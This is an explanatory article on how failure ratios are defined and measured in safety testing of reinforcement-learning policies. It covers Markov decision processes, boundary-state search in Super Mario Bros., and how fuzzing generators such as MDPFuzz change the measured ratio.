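# Failure ratios in the safety testing of reinforcement learning policies

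## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning policy to fail a test?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation the agent can meet. The policy is usually a neural network. Policies can be trained to play video games, park cars or keep simulated humanoids on their feet.

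Anyone who wants to rely on such a policy needs some idea of how often it does something unsafe. The most direct way to find out is to test it in many situations and divide the number of failures by the number of attempts, which gives a failure ratio. This ratio depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a failure, and different researchers define these terms differently.

### A car in a car park

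Take a car that must drive into a free parking slot without hitting anything. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, tested an agent with this task in a simulator. The standard mathematical description of the car's world is a Markov decision process, which consists of

- a set of states (where the car is, which way it points, how fast it moves, which slots are full), with one of them as the starting state;
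- a set of actions (steer, accelerate, brake);
- a transition function P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives for that step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. How the car got there makes no difference.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) adds terminal states, in which the process stops. These are either goal states (the car is parked in its slot) or unsafe states (the car has hit something). Entering an unsafe state is a safety violation.

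A policy π assigns each state an action or, in some cases, a probability for each action. An episode is one run from the starting state until a terminal state or a time limit. A trace ⟨s₀, a₁, r₁, s₁, …, aₙ, rₙ, sₙ⟩ lists the states, actions and rewards of all or part of an episode in order.

Even a deterministic policy may pass a test on one run and crash on the next from the same starting situation, because its environment can be random. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, other vehicles take a random direction at each intersection, and Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, knew of no way to control all of the simulator's randomness. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) treats a deterministic policy in a random environment as normal in safety-critical work.

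### Why not just look at the reward?

Training already scores each episode by its return, which is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards are usually discounted, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, but a high average return does not necessarily mean that the policy is safe.

The return can hide failures partly because it is averaged over episodes. If a clean drive earns 100 points, a crash earns nothing, and one drive in a thousand ends in a crash, the average is 99.9. This crash rate is realistic for simulated agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to drive in a racing simulator and rewarded them for forward progress without crashing. The median agent still hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes, the worst about once in 200, and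 the best about once in 2,700. At a rate of one in 1,000, someone who averages the return over 300 episodes has a 74% chance of seeing no crash.

The reward may also be a poor measure of safety to begin with. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine published reward functions for driving and computed the return of two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination; in the other it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The remaining two ranked the trips correctly, but even they would accept collisions more often than the rate Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American driver of 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

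A bigger penalty for failure doesn't always make an agent safer. Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. The agents lost 25 points when they lost a life and could earn at most 5 for a single step forward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a death twenty steps ahead counts for only about 3 points in the present decision. Tappler and colleagues suspected that the penalty was too weak for one of their agents. They also tried a reward scheme with fewer positive rewards, so that a death would matter more relative to them. After the same amount of training, the agents were less safe in all but one of the comparisons. They may have learned less well from sparse rewards.

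Reward is still related to safety. Across all their agents, at four stages of training, Tappler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.7 between average reward and frequency of failure, so agents with more reward tended to fail less. But that correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and among the lightly trained agents the safest one earned the least reward. Reward can also be too coarse to show how close a policy came to failing. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful test earns the same reward, as *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out, so a test in which the pole nearly fell scores the same as one in which it hardly moved.

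### Why not read the code?

A reviewer could look through a hand-written parking controller for the line that brakes when an obstacle comes within two metres and check that the condition is right, but a learned policy has no such line. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) used CARLA to test a driving policy with 1.5 million trained weights. Whatever the policy has learned about braking is spread across many of those weights, which also affect the other things it does.

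Formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a network never produces a forbidden output, would be better than reading or testing. But in 2022 Tappler and colleagues judged that the available methods could not yet handle networks of industrial size. Most testers therefore treat the policy as a black box, putting it in a situation and observing what it does.

### The parts of a test case

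To turn a situation into a test case, the tester must specify how the agent gets into it, how many steps the agent then takes, and which states count as unsafe.

Often the tester sets up the starting situation in the simulator. For the parking car, Xu and colleagues use 24 numbers that encode the goal slot, the car's initial position and heading, and which slots are occupied. Kang and colleagues use 66 numbers for CARLA, including the two ends of the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Tappler and colleagues instead replay a fixed list of actions from the start of the game and then hand control to the policy. This works even if the tester cannot load an arbitrary state. Their lists end at or close to boundary states, where staying safe is still possible but one action may lead to a state where it isn't.

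After the handover the policy acts for a fixed number of steps, the test length l. If it reaches an unsafe state within those steps, the verdict is fail. Otherwise it is pass. The rules that researchers have used vary quite a bit:

| Agent | What counts as failure | Step limit | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. player | loses a life | 40 | Tappler and colleagues |
| Simulated humanoid | falls | 300 | Xu and colleagues |
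| Car in CARLA | collides, or does not reach its destination | 200 | Kang and colleagues |
| Mountain Car (an underpowered car in a valley) | does not get up the hill | 200 | Kang and colleagues |
| Cart Pole | pole tilts too far or cart strays too far | 400 | Mazouni and Gotlieb |
| Lunar Lander | crashes or leaves the visible area | 1,000 | Mazouni and Gotlieb |

Kang and colleagues label every failure a "crash", even in Mountain Car, where the car only runs out of time. Xu and colleagues count a parking test as failed if the car either collides or does not park. A failure ratio under such a rule combines unsafe behavior with failure to complete the task, and readers can't separate the two without a breakdown.

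### Short tests hide failures

Suppose the parking car sets off towards a pillar and will hit it after 60 steps. The policy passes a test of 40 steps, because the test ends before the collision, but fails a test of 100 steps. This is why Tappler and colleagues want tests to be considerably longer than the shortest path to the next unsafe state.

Test length affects the failure ratio just as strongly when the danger is spread across the whole test. If a policy has a 1% chance of crashing at every step, it fails about 10% of 10-step tests, 33% of 40-step tests and 87% of 200-step tests. The policy is identical in each case, so a failure ratio is almost meaningless unless the test length is also given.

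Under a rule that counts only collisions, a longer test can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. A deadline has the opposite effect, since a car that needs 230 steps to arrive fails a 200-step test but passes a 300-step one. The CARLA rule includes both collisions and a deadline, so it is hard to predict whether a longer test would raise or lower its failure ratio.

### Is the failure the policy's fault?

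We learn nothing about a policy from a failed test that no policy could pass. If the car starts one metre from a wall at full speed, for example, it will crash whatever the policy does. Tappler and colleagues call a state "bad" if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it, and they avoid bad states in their tests. They also discard a test case as invalid if replaying its actions consistently ends the game before the policy takes over.

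In a complicated simulator, nobody has a list of the bad states, so Kang and colleagues use a second, independently trained policy and count a failure only if that policy completes the same task. This cautious rule probably discards some real failures, because the second policy in CARLA itself fails 2.5% of randomly generated tests. If both policies crash in a situation that a better driver could have handled, the failure isn't counted. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) covers work on deciding whether a failure is real under the heading "bug confirmation", including attempts to use planning heuristics instead of computing a second policy.

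### The ratio

Because of chance, one attempt per test case may not be enough. Call one play of one test case by one policy an execution. A test suite has m test cases, the tester executes each of them n times, and test case i fails kᵢ times. Then

failure ratio = (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ) / (m × n)

For a single test case, kᵢ/n is its own frequency of failure.

Here is an invented example with three test cases and ten executions of each:

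| Test case | Failures in 10 executions |
|---|---|
| Wide, empty slot | 0 |
| Slot beside a moving car | 2 |
| Slot behind a pillar | 10 |

Across all executions, the failure ratio is 12/30 = 0.4. If we count test cases instead, two of the three fail at least once, a ratio of 0.67, and one fails every time, a ratio of 0.33. All three ratios correctly describe the same thirty executions.

As the number of executions per test case, n, grows, the share of test cases that fail at least once tends to rise and the share that always fail tends to fall. For example, if the true chance of failure beside the moving car is 0.2, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.2 with one execution and 0.89 with ten. The expected failure ratio stays the same for any n, and more executions only make the estimate more precise. Failure ratios are therefore comparable between studies that use different numbers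 of executions per test, if the rest of the set-up matches, but counts of test cases that ever failed are not.

Papers differ in which of these they count. Tappler and colleagues execute each Mario test ten times and report the relative frequency of fails, as in the formula. Xu and colleagues execute each of 50 generated tests once and count novel failures, whose starting configurations do not match those of failures recorded during training. Kang and colleagues divide the number of unique crashes by the number of test cases, treating two crashes as distinct if they differ in either the starting seed or the path that followed. Mazouni and Gotlieb count the faults found in 5,000 tests. Where they can, they also fix the environment's random choices so that a test case gives the same result every time. One execution is then enough to determine whether the policy passes the test, but only for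 those fixed choices. In their version of Lunar Lander, for example, the landscape never changes.

### Executions and runs

A run is one repetition of the whole experiment with a new random seed, for example retraining the policy or starting a new campaign of test generation. In *DreamTest*, one run contains 50 executions of generated tests, and each method has ten runs. Papers use "run" and "execution" inconsistently. Mazouni and Gotlieb use "execution" for an entire campaign of 5,000 tests, which they repeat with five random seeds (three for CARLA).

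Executing a test case more times shows more precisely how one policy behaves in one situation. It doesn't show how a policy trained the same way from another seed would behave, or what another test-generation campaign would find. The tester needs more training or test-generation runs to learn that, and each run yields one failure ratio.

Studies usually report the mean of those ratios and their standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared differences between each run's ratio and the mean, divided by the number of runs minus one. Ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Kang and colleagues instead report the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, so their figure of 6.61% ± 4.6% for random testing in CARLA means a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

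## How does a search of the environment produce a test suite and a failure ratio?

Most moments in a game of Super Mario Bros. are harmless, so a policy tested at random moments would pass most of the tests, and the tester would learn little about how it handles danger. Tappler and colleagues therefore look for the dangerous moments first. They have a simple search program play the level, and their test cases are the places where it ran into trouble, backed up and then found a way on.

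The search program is independent of the policy under test and needs no model of how the game works. It only has to try actions and observe whether they lead to finishing the level or losing a life. The idea comes from competitions in which programs play Mario or the dungeon game NetHack. Symbolic programs performed best there, solving the task faster than neural networks.

### A search that backs up

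The program uses depth-first search, which means that it follows one line of play as far as it can before it tries another:

1. In the current state, try an action and look at the state that follows.
2. If that state is new and safe, carry on from there.
3. If it is unsafe, or the search has been there before, go back and try the next action.
4. If no action is left, mark the current state as explored and go back one step further.
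5. Stop on reaching a goal state.

Removing the explored states leaves a single path from the start to the goal, which Tappler and colleagues call the reference trace. It solves the task, though not necessarily well. A state on this path is a boundary state if the search went from it into an explored state before finding the next state on the path.

Their paper includes a small example with two actions, a and b. The states are numbered in the order the search finds them.

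| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a | The search reaches s₁ |
| s₁ | a | It reaches s₂, goes on to visit s₃, s₄ and s₅, finds no way to the goal and returns to s₁ |
| s₁ | b | It reaches s₆ |
| s₆ | a | It reaches s₇ |
| s₇ | a | It reaches s₈, goes on to visit s₉, finds no way to the goal and returns to s₇ |
| s₇ | b | It reaches s₁₀, a goal state, and stops |

The reference trace, without its rewards, is s₀, a, s₁, b, s₆, a, s₇, b, s₁₀. The boundary states are s₁ and s₇, because the search chose a wrong action at each of them.

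The search never tried b in s₀ or s₆, because a worked there. If b leads from s₆ into a pit, then s₆ is just as dangerous as s₇, but the suite will contain no test for it. And if the search had tried b first in s₇, it would have reached the goal at once without discovering that a leads nowhere. So the list of boundary states depends partly on the order in which the search tries the actions. Tappler and colleagues claim only that their list is a subset of all the boundary states.

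### Bad states and boundary states

Bad states and boundary states are formally defined independently of the search. A state is *bad* if every policy reaches an unsafe state from it with probability 1. A state s is a *boundary state* if it is not bad and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some action a and some bad state s′.

Mario is in a bad state when he is falling into a pit, because no button press can save him even though he is still alive. He is in a boundary state when he is at the edge of the pit and still has time to jump.

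The search can only approximate these definitions because it cannot check every policy. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) reuses the method and describes its logic more loosely. The failed branches suggest that danger is close, and the reference trace suggests that the policy can still avoid it.

This reasoning can go wrong where the agent can return to a place it has already visited. Suppose a corridor has an empty alcove, and the only way out of the alcove is back into the corridor. The search enters the alcove, finds that every move leads to a place it has already visited, marks the alcove as explored and returns. By the rule above, the entrance to the alcove is now a boundary state, although the alcove is safe. Such false boundary states add easy tests to the suite and lower the failure ratio.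 They should be rare in Mario, because Tappler and colleagues allowed the search only two actions, running fast and jumping to the right, and an agent that only moves right hardly ever returns to the same place. They are more likely in mazes, and the 2024 study includes several.

With two actions, the search is fast. In the 2022 study it took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster. In the 2024 study it took an average of 8 seconds for the first level of the game, 153 seconds for the second, and less than a fifth of a second for each of four small mazes. Tappler and colleagues suggest merging states that differ only in irrelevant ways. If the state includes the time on the game clock, for instance, no two states are the same and the search can't recognise a loop.

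### How often must the search repeat an action?

In a random environment, a search that tries an action once sees only one of its possible outcomes. Tappler and colleagues therefore repeat each action. They calculate the number of repetitions as

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

where p is the smallest probability of any transition that can happen at all, and c is the confidence the tester wants.

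The formula comes from the chance of missing an outcome. An outcome with probability p fails to appear in one try with probability 1 − p, and it never appears in n independent tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this last probability to be at most 1 − c. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c for n gives the formula. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the result is 21.9, so the search must try every action 22 times.

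According to Tappler and colleagues, 22 repetitions give 90% confidence that the search has visited any reachable state. This is too strong, because the formula covers a single transition. Suppose that 100 different transitions each have probability 0.1 and occur independently of each other. The search sees each one with probability 0.9015, but it sees all of them with probability 0.9015¹⁰⁰, which is about 1 in 32,000. To see N such transitions jointly with probability c, it needs

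n = log(1 − c^(1/N)) / log(1 − p)

| Transitions that must all appear (each with p = 0.1) | Chance of seeing them all with 22 repetitions | Repetitions needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 22 |
| 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 109 |

Even for one particular state, 22 repetitions may not be enough. If the only way to reach it is through five such transitions in a row, the search gets there with a probability of about 0.6. The search also stops at the first goal state, which leaves much of the environment unvisited, and the confidence level can apply only where the search has tried everything.

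The required number of repetitions grows slowly with the number of transitions. Going from one transition to 10,000 multiplies it by five. An error in p matters more, and the tester of a black box usually has to guess p. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.01 instead of the assumed 0.1, 22 repetitions reveal it only 20% of the time, and the search would need 230 to reach 90%.

The same difficulty arises in research on inferring a model of an unknown machine from its responses, from which Tappler and colleagues took the idea of repeating actions. They cite *Learning Nondeterministic Mealy Machines* (Khalili and Tacchella, 2014), which infers models of systems that may respond differently to the same input. *Active Learning of Nondeterministic Finite State Machines* (Pacharoen, Aoki and colleagues, 2013) states what such methods assume. Under its "complete testing assumption", repeating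 an input some number k of times produces every possible response. This number isn't known in advance, so the tester has to choose a value. Pacharoen and colleagues' algorithm finishes whatever value is chosen, but they prove that it infers the right model only if the value is large enough.

Too few repetitions can cause two kinds of error in a test suite. If the search misses a rare fatal outcome, it may overlook a boundary state and leave the suite without a test at a dangerous place. The search may also abandon a state from which the policy could have escaped, if it misses a rare lucky outcome.

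### Three test suites from one path

Let d₁, …, dₘ be the steps at which the reference trace reaches its m boundary states, and let A(d) be the trace's first d actions. Each test case is a list of actions to replay before the policy takes over.

The *simple boundary suite* puts the policy exactly at each boundary state:

ST = { A(dᵢ) : 1 ≤ i ≤ m }

The *boundary interval suite* also starts a little earlier and a little later on the same path. With an interval size w,

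IT(w) = { A(dᵢ + o) : 1 ≤ i ≤ m, −w ≤ o ≤ w }

Software testers have long done something similar. If a form accepts ages from 18 to 65, they try 17, 18 and 19, because programmers often get the limits slightly wrong.

The *action coverage suite* follows the reference trace until k steps before the boundary state and then plays every possible sequence of k actions. If 𝒜 is the set of actions,

AC(k) = { A(dᵢ − k) followed by c : 1 ≤ i ≤ m, c ∈ 𝒜ᵏ }

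This uses another idea from software testing, that some faults appear only when particular inputs occur together. For example, Mario may clear a pit easily if he arrives running, but not if he has just landed from another jump.

In the 2024 study, the search produced 16 test cases for the fourth level of Super Mario Bros. and 31 for the third, which is relatively short but full of pits. For 16 boundary states, the suites would have these sizes:

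| Suite | Test cases per boundary state | Test cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple boundary | 1 | 16 |
| Boundary interval, w = 1 | 3 | 48 |
| Boundary interval, w = 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Action coverage, k = 1, two actions | 2 | 32 |
| Action coverage, k = 2, two actions | 4 | 64 |
| Action coverage, k = 2, five actions | 25 | 400 |

The interval sizes are upper limits. If two boundary states lie close together on the path, their intervals overlap and some test cases coincide.

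The action coverage suite has |𝒜|ᵏ test cases per boundary state, so running it soon takes a lot of computation. If the tester executes each of 400 test cases ten times and lets the policy act for 40 steps each time, the policy may have to choose 160,000 actions. On the second level of the game, Tappler and colleagues could not finish the k = 2 suite for the agent with the most actions before they had to submit their paper.

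All three suites stay on or near one path through the level, so they can easily miss failures elsewhere.

### Why leave out the bad states?

Testers of ordinary software try inputs on both sides of a boundary. For the age form, 17 is a useful test because the program should reject it. For a policy, however, the states past the boundary are bad states, where failure is certain, so Tappler and colleagues keep the interval tests on the reference trace.

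Tests from bad states would also distort the ratio. Suppose one policy fails 2 of 16 tests, a ratio of 0.125, and another fails 6, a ratio of 0.375. If the tester adds four tests from bad states, both policies fail all four, and the ratios become 6/20 = 0.3 and 10/20 = 0.5. Both policies look worse, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.2, although neither policy has changed.

Kang and colleagues needed a second trained policy to show that a failed task was possible. Here the rest of the reference trace shows this if the environment is deterministic, because a policy that copies the remaining actions passes the test. The search for Mario used only two actions, and all the agents that Tappler and colleagues tested could take both, so in a deterministic game any of them could have passed every test in the simple suite.

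The action coverage suite lacks this guarantee, because its last k actions can take Mario off the reference trace. Some combinations of actions may drop him into a pit before the policy takes over. Tappler and colleagues discard a test case if its replay consistently ends the game, but Mario does not lose his life until he has finished falling. If the policy takes over while he is still falling, the test case stays in the suite and the policy is sure to fail it. This suite's failure ratio may therefore include failures that no policy could have avoided.

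### A floor above zero

In a random environment, even the simple suite can contain failures that no policy can prevent. If the best possible policy fails with probability 0.99 from some state, that state isn't bad by the formal definition and can stay in the suite.

Suppose that at 4 of 16 boundary states the ground is icy, and Mario slips into the pit with probability 0.1 whatever he does. A perfect policy passes the other twelve tests every time and still has an expected failure ratio of (4 × 0.1) / 16 = 0.025. In general, if qᵢ is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve on test case i, no policy can have an expected ratio below

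(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ) / m

Randomness during the replay can raise this floor further. The same list of actions may usually bring Mario to the edge of a pit but sometimes drop him into it. The rule against invalid test cases removes only those whose replay consistently ends the game, so this one would stay in the suite.

In their 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues deliberately add some randomness. In 1% of the steps, on average, the tester ignores the policy and plays a random action. They do this to reach more states and to see how close a policy comes to danger, since one that keeps its distance can survive a wrong move. At a boundary state, however, the agent is already too close to danger to survive one. If it has two actions and one is fatal, a random action drawn with equal odds kills it half the time, so every policy fails at least 0.5% of the executions that start there.

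So a ratio of 0.03 could belong to a nearly perfect policy or to one whose failures are mostly avoidable, depending on the floor. A tester can roughly estimate the floor by replaying the whole reference trace many times and counting how often the agent dies after each boundary state. The best policy does at least as well as this fixed list of actions, so the floor cannot be higher than the average of those frequencies.

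### What happened in Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tried the method on Mario-playing agents from a public tutorial. Each agent receives the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. It needs four images because a single one doesn't show whether Mario is rising or falling.

The agents differed in the actions they had:

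- The "2-moves" agent could run fast and jump to the right.
- The "basic" agent could also run slowly to the right and to the left.
- The "right-complex" agent could not run left, but it could press up and down, which gave it the largest set of actions.

The main results come from executing each test case ten times, for 40 steps each time, with agents trained for 80,000 episodes. That is twice as many episodes as the tutorial suggests, and the agents had almost stopped improving by then.

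Every agent committed safety violations in every suite. On the simple suite, the right-complex agent failed in about 38% of the executions and the 2-moves agent in 10%. The search had chosen the test cases without using either agent, so both faced the same situations, and the difference is unlikely to come from an easier set of tests. The 2-moves agent may have failed less often because a smaller set of actions is easier to learn, or because having fewer actions leaves fewer ways to go wrong. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, though Tappler and colleagues favour the first.

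Failure ratios also differ widely between boundary states, which the average doesn't show. The right-complex agent failed least often at the early ones, which it had explored the most. Every training episode starts at the beginning of the level, so an agent that often dies halfway gets little practice with the second half. At the third and fourth boundary states, only the interval suite revealed failures, so a tester using the simple suite alone would have thought those states safe.

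The agents trained with sparse rewards, which were mostly less safe, are another example. The ordinary right-complex agent was unsafe at the twelfth boundary state. Its sparse-reward counterpart was safe there but did worse at most other places, especially early in the level. A single ratio for each agent would show which one failed more often, but not that they tended to fail in different places.

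Ten executions per test case are too few to estimate the failure rate at any one state reliably. At the eleventh boundary state, the simple suite found failures in the sparse-reward agent, while a larger suite that included the same test case found none. Tappler and colleagues attribute this to chance, which is plausible. If the agent fails this test 7% of the time, the probability of no failures in ten executions is 0.48, and the probability of at least one is 0.52. The chance that the simple suite shows a failure and the larger one doesn't is therefore 0.52 × 0.48, or about one in four.

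The fixed test length also makes the results for individual places less precise. Within 40 steps, Mario may get past one pit and die in the next, and the failure counts against the boundary state where the test began. In the 2024 study, the tests stop before the policy reaches the next boundary state, so that each test covers a single danger.

Agents trained on the second level did considerably worse. At several boundary states, even the 2-moves agent, again the safest, failed almost every time. The search had got past those states with the same two actions, so the failures probably reflect what the agent had learned and not an impossible situation. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the agents did worse because the level has more boundary states. This is a weaker explanation, because the failure ratio is an average over test cases, and adding cases doesn't raise an average unless they are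 also harder.

### Did the safer agents also earn more reward?

On each of the first two levels, the safest of the well-trained agents also earned the most reward. This fits the correlation of −0.7 between reward and frequency of failure.

The data leave the strength of this relationship very uncertain. They cover only twelve policies, from three sets of actions at four stages of training. If the twelve were independent, a correlation of −0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to −0.21, but they are not, since the same agent appears at several stages of its training. Using all the test suites for each policy adds little information, because the suites share many test cases.

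Tappler and colleagues also compared the agents' reward with that of traces produced without an agent, starting the agents from points along those traces. They made the traces by randomly changing the reference trace over 50 generations of 50 action lists each, favouring lists that reached new states, earned reward and finished quickly. When started early in the level, only the well-trained 2-moves agent collected more reward than the traces. The basic agent hardly improved between 20,000 and 80,000 episodes. The researchers attribute this to its ability to move left, which greatly increases the number of states it can meet.

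## How does the way tests are generated change the ratio?

When Kang and colleagues tested a driving policy in CARLA on randomly drawn situations, its failure ratio was 6.61%. When a fuzzer chose the situations, the same policy's ratio was 15.19%. The ratio rose because the fuzzer put the policy in difficult situations more often, not because the policy had become less safe.

Let f(s) be the probability that the policy fails when it starts in situation s, and let g(s) be the share of tests that a generator places there. The expected failure ratio is the sum over all situations of

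g(s) × f(s)

The tester controls g but not f, which depends on the policy and its environment. Suppose 95% of the situations in a car park are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01, and 5% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.4. Random sampling gives an expected ratio of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0295. A generator that takes half its tests from the hard situations gives 0.205, about seven times as high.

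The search that Tappler and colleagues used for Mario fixed g before any policy was tested. Many other generators change g during testing, depending on how the policy behaves.

### Random starting conditions

The simplest generator draws each number that describes the starting situation from a set range, then runs the policy. It ignores the results of earlier tests. Kang and colleagues first ran 1,000 such tests on each candidate policy to select policies that rarely fail for their study. The policies they chose had failure rates of 1.1% in Mountain Car, 7.2% in CARLA, and 1.6% in Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground.

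Random testing still requires the tester to choose the ranges that tests are drawn from. If a robot falls whenever it starts with a lean of more than 8 degrees, it fails 20% of tests drawn evenly from leans of up to 10 degrees in either direction, and 60% if the limit is 20 degrees. Published studies also use different ranges. To test simulated humanoids, Xu and colleagues shifted each of 47 numbers describing the starting pose by up to 0.03, while *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* allowed shifts of only 0.01. The same humanoid could therefore have a different failure ratio under random testing in each study.

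Random testing is slow when failures are rare. If the policy fails with probability p on each test, finding the first failure takes 1/p tests on average, or 1,000 tests when p = 0.001. Most other generators are designed to find failures in fewer tests.

### The fuzzing loop

MDPFuzz, which Mazouni and Gotlieb re-implemented for their replication study, begins with random starts and then modifies them:

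1. Draw a number of random starts and run the policy from each.
2. Change each start slightly, run the policy again, and record how much the return changed. This difference, ignoring its sign, is the start's sensitivity.
3. Put all the starts in a pool.
4. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
5. Change it at random and run the policy from the new start.
6. If the policy fails, save the new start as a failure. If it passes but earns less reward than it did from the old start, add the new start to the pool.
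7. Repeat from step 4 until the time or the number of tests runs out.

Suppose the pool contains three parking starts with sensitivities of 1, 4 and 15, so the fuzzer picks them with probabilities of 5%, 20% and 75%. The third start is near a pillar, and the policy earns 80 points from it. A random change moves the car 20 centimetres closer to the pillar, and the policy still parks but earns only 65. The new start goes into the pool, and a later change may move the car closer still. The pool therefore drifts towards starts with low rewards and, if low reward is a sign of danger, towards failures.

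The original MDPFuzz also uses a coverage measure to keep starts that lead to unfamiliar states, but Mazouni and Gotlieb found more faults without this measure in most cases.

They also found bugs in the original code that could affect its results. In a task where several agents navigate together, the pool did not store copies of the starting states, so the stored states kept changing while the tests ran. The pool therefore filled with the final states of old tests, including some where the agents had already failed. In Bipedal Walker, about 20% of the random changes left the starting state unchanged. An unchanged start usually repeats a test that the policy has already passed, so this bug probably lowered the failure ratio.

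### Searching for different kinds of failure

A fuzzer that has found one weak spot may keep producing slight variations of the same crash. Quality diversity search algorithms are meant to avoid this by sorting tests by what the policy does in them.

For the parking car, the tester might describe each episode by the car's average speed and its smallest distance from an obstacle. These numbers place the episode in a cell of a grid, and each cell holds at most one test. The search picks tests from the grid, changes them at random and runs the policy on them. It keeps a new test if its cell is empty or if the policy earned less reward on it than on the test already there. The search can keep both a slow scrape against a wall and a fast collision in the open lane, because they are in different cells.

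Quality-diversity search doesn't always spread the tests out. *Failure-Based Testing* observed that once the search had found a failure, it concentrated on changing that test. In Cart Pole, it found many failures but missed those where the cart starts at the far left with no speed. Slight changes to a starting state that fails often produce another failure, so this behaviour raises the failure ratio, even if most of the failures come from one weakness.

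### Six generators and the same three policies

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with MDPFuzz, a quality-diversity method they call QDFuzz, and three others:

- CureFuzz prefers situations that are new to it. It judges novelty by how badly a neural network predicts an output for them.
- G-Model generates starts with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use.
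- SeqDivFuzz cuts a test short if the episode looks too much like earlier ones.

Each method had 12 hours to test the same policy on the same hardware, and the researchers repeated each campaign with five random seeds. The table gives the mean number of unique valid crashes as a share of all tests. A crash is valid here if a second policy completed the same task.

| Generator | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
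|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.91% | 1.81% | 6.61% |
| MDPFuzz | 1.31% | 3.32% | 15.19% |
| CureFuzz | 1.21% | 1.14% | 6.33% |
| G-Model | 0.49% | 1.04% | 7.92% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.21% | 1.32% | 3.81% |
| QDFuzz | 1.20% | 5.56% | 9.02% |

The highest failure ratio is nearly three times the lowest in Mountain Car, four times in CARLA and over five times in Bipedal Walker. Some of the CARLA figures are quite uncertain, since the standard deviation for MDPFuzz is over 6 percentage points.

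Several of the guided methods did worse than random testing. SeqDivFuzz may have done worse partly because it stops some tests early and misses any failures that would have come later. CureFuzz started with 1,000 starts and found exactly 1,000 crashes in Bipedal Walker in all five campaigns. It probably drops a start once it has produced a crash, which would limit its crash count however fragile the policy was. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard starts aggressively and ran out of them well before the 12 hours were over.

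The best generator also depends on whether we look at the ratio or the number of crashes. In Bipedal Walker:

| Generator | Tests in 12 hours | Unique valid crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% |

QDFuzz had the highest ratio but found fewer crashes than random testing, because it ran less than a third as many tests. The number of crashes per hour matters more than the ratio when a test takes a fraction of a second in a simulator, but less when each test needs a real robot and someone to pick it up afterwards.

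Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. That can explain its lead over slow methods such as G-Model, but not its lead over random testing, which ran more tests in all three environments. MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing because a larger share of its tests failed.

### Using human knowledge of what is hard

MDPFuzz and QDFuzz look for low rewards, which doesn't help in Cart Pole, where every successful test earns the same reward. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes prior random testing, which uses what people already know about the task instead of the reward. For example, a pole is harder to balance if it starts at a high speed, and a road is harder to drive on if it has more traffic.

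The tester first names the hardest value of each number that describes the start. In Cart Pole, these are the two ends of each range. The method then spreads its tests over the space, starting with the ends:

1. Choose the first test at random.
2. For each number, find the value furthest from all the values in earlier tests.
3. Take the number with the largest gap, relative to its range, and give it a value at or near the one found.
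4. Keep only the earlier tests that have a similar value for that number, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the numbers still to be set.
5. When all the numbers have values, add the test to the suite and start the next one.

Suppose a number ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.2 and 0.7. The middle of the gap, 0.45, is 0.25 from the nearest tested values, but 1 is 0.3 from 0.7, so the method chooses a value at or near 1. It tends to choose the ends of the range early because they have neighbours on only one side.

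In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be in the middle of the range, where the car is at the bottom of the valley with no speed. The method therefore replaces each value t between 0 and 1 with 0.5 − t if t is at most 0.5, and with 1.5 − t otherwise. Both 0 and 1 become 0.5, so tests that would have been at the ends of the range are in the middle instead.

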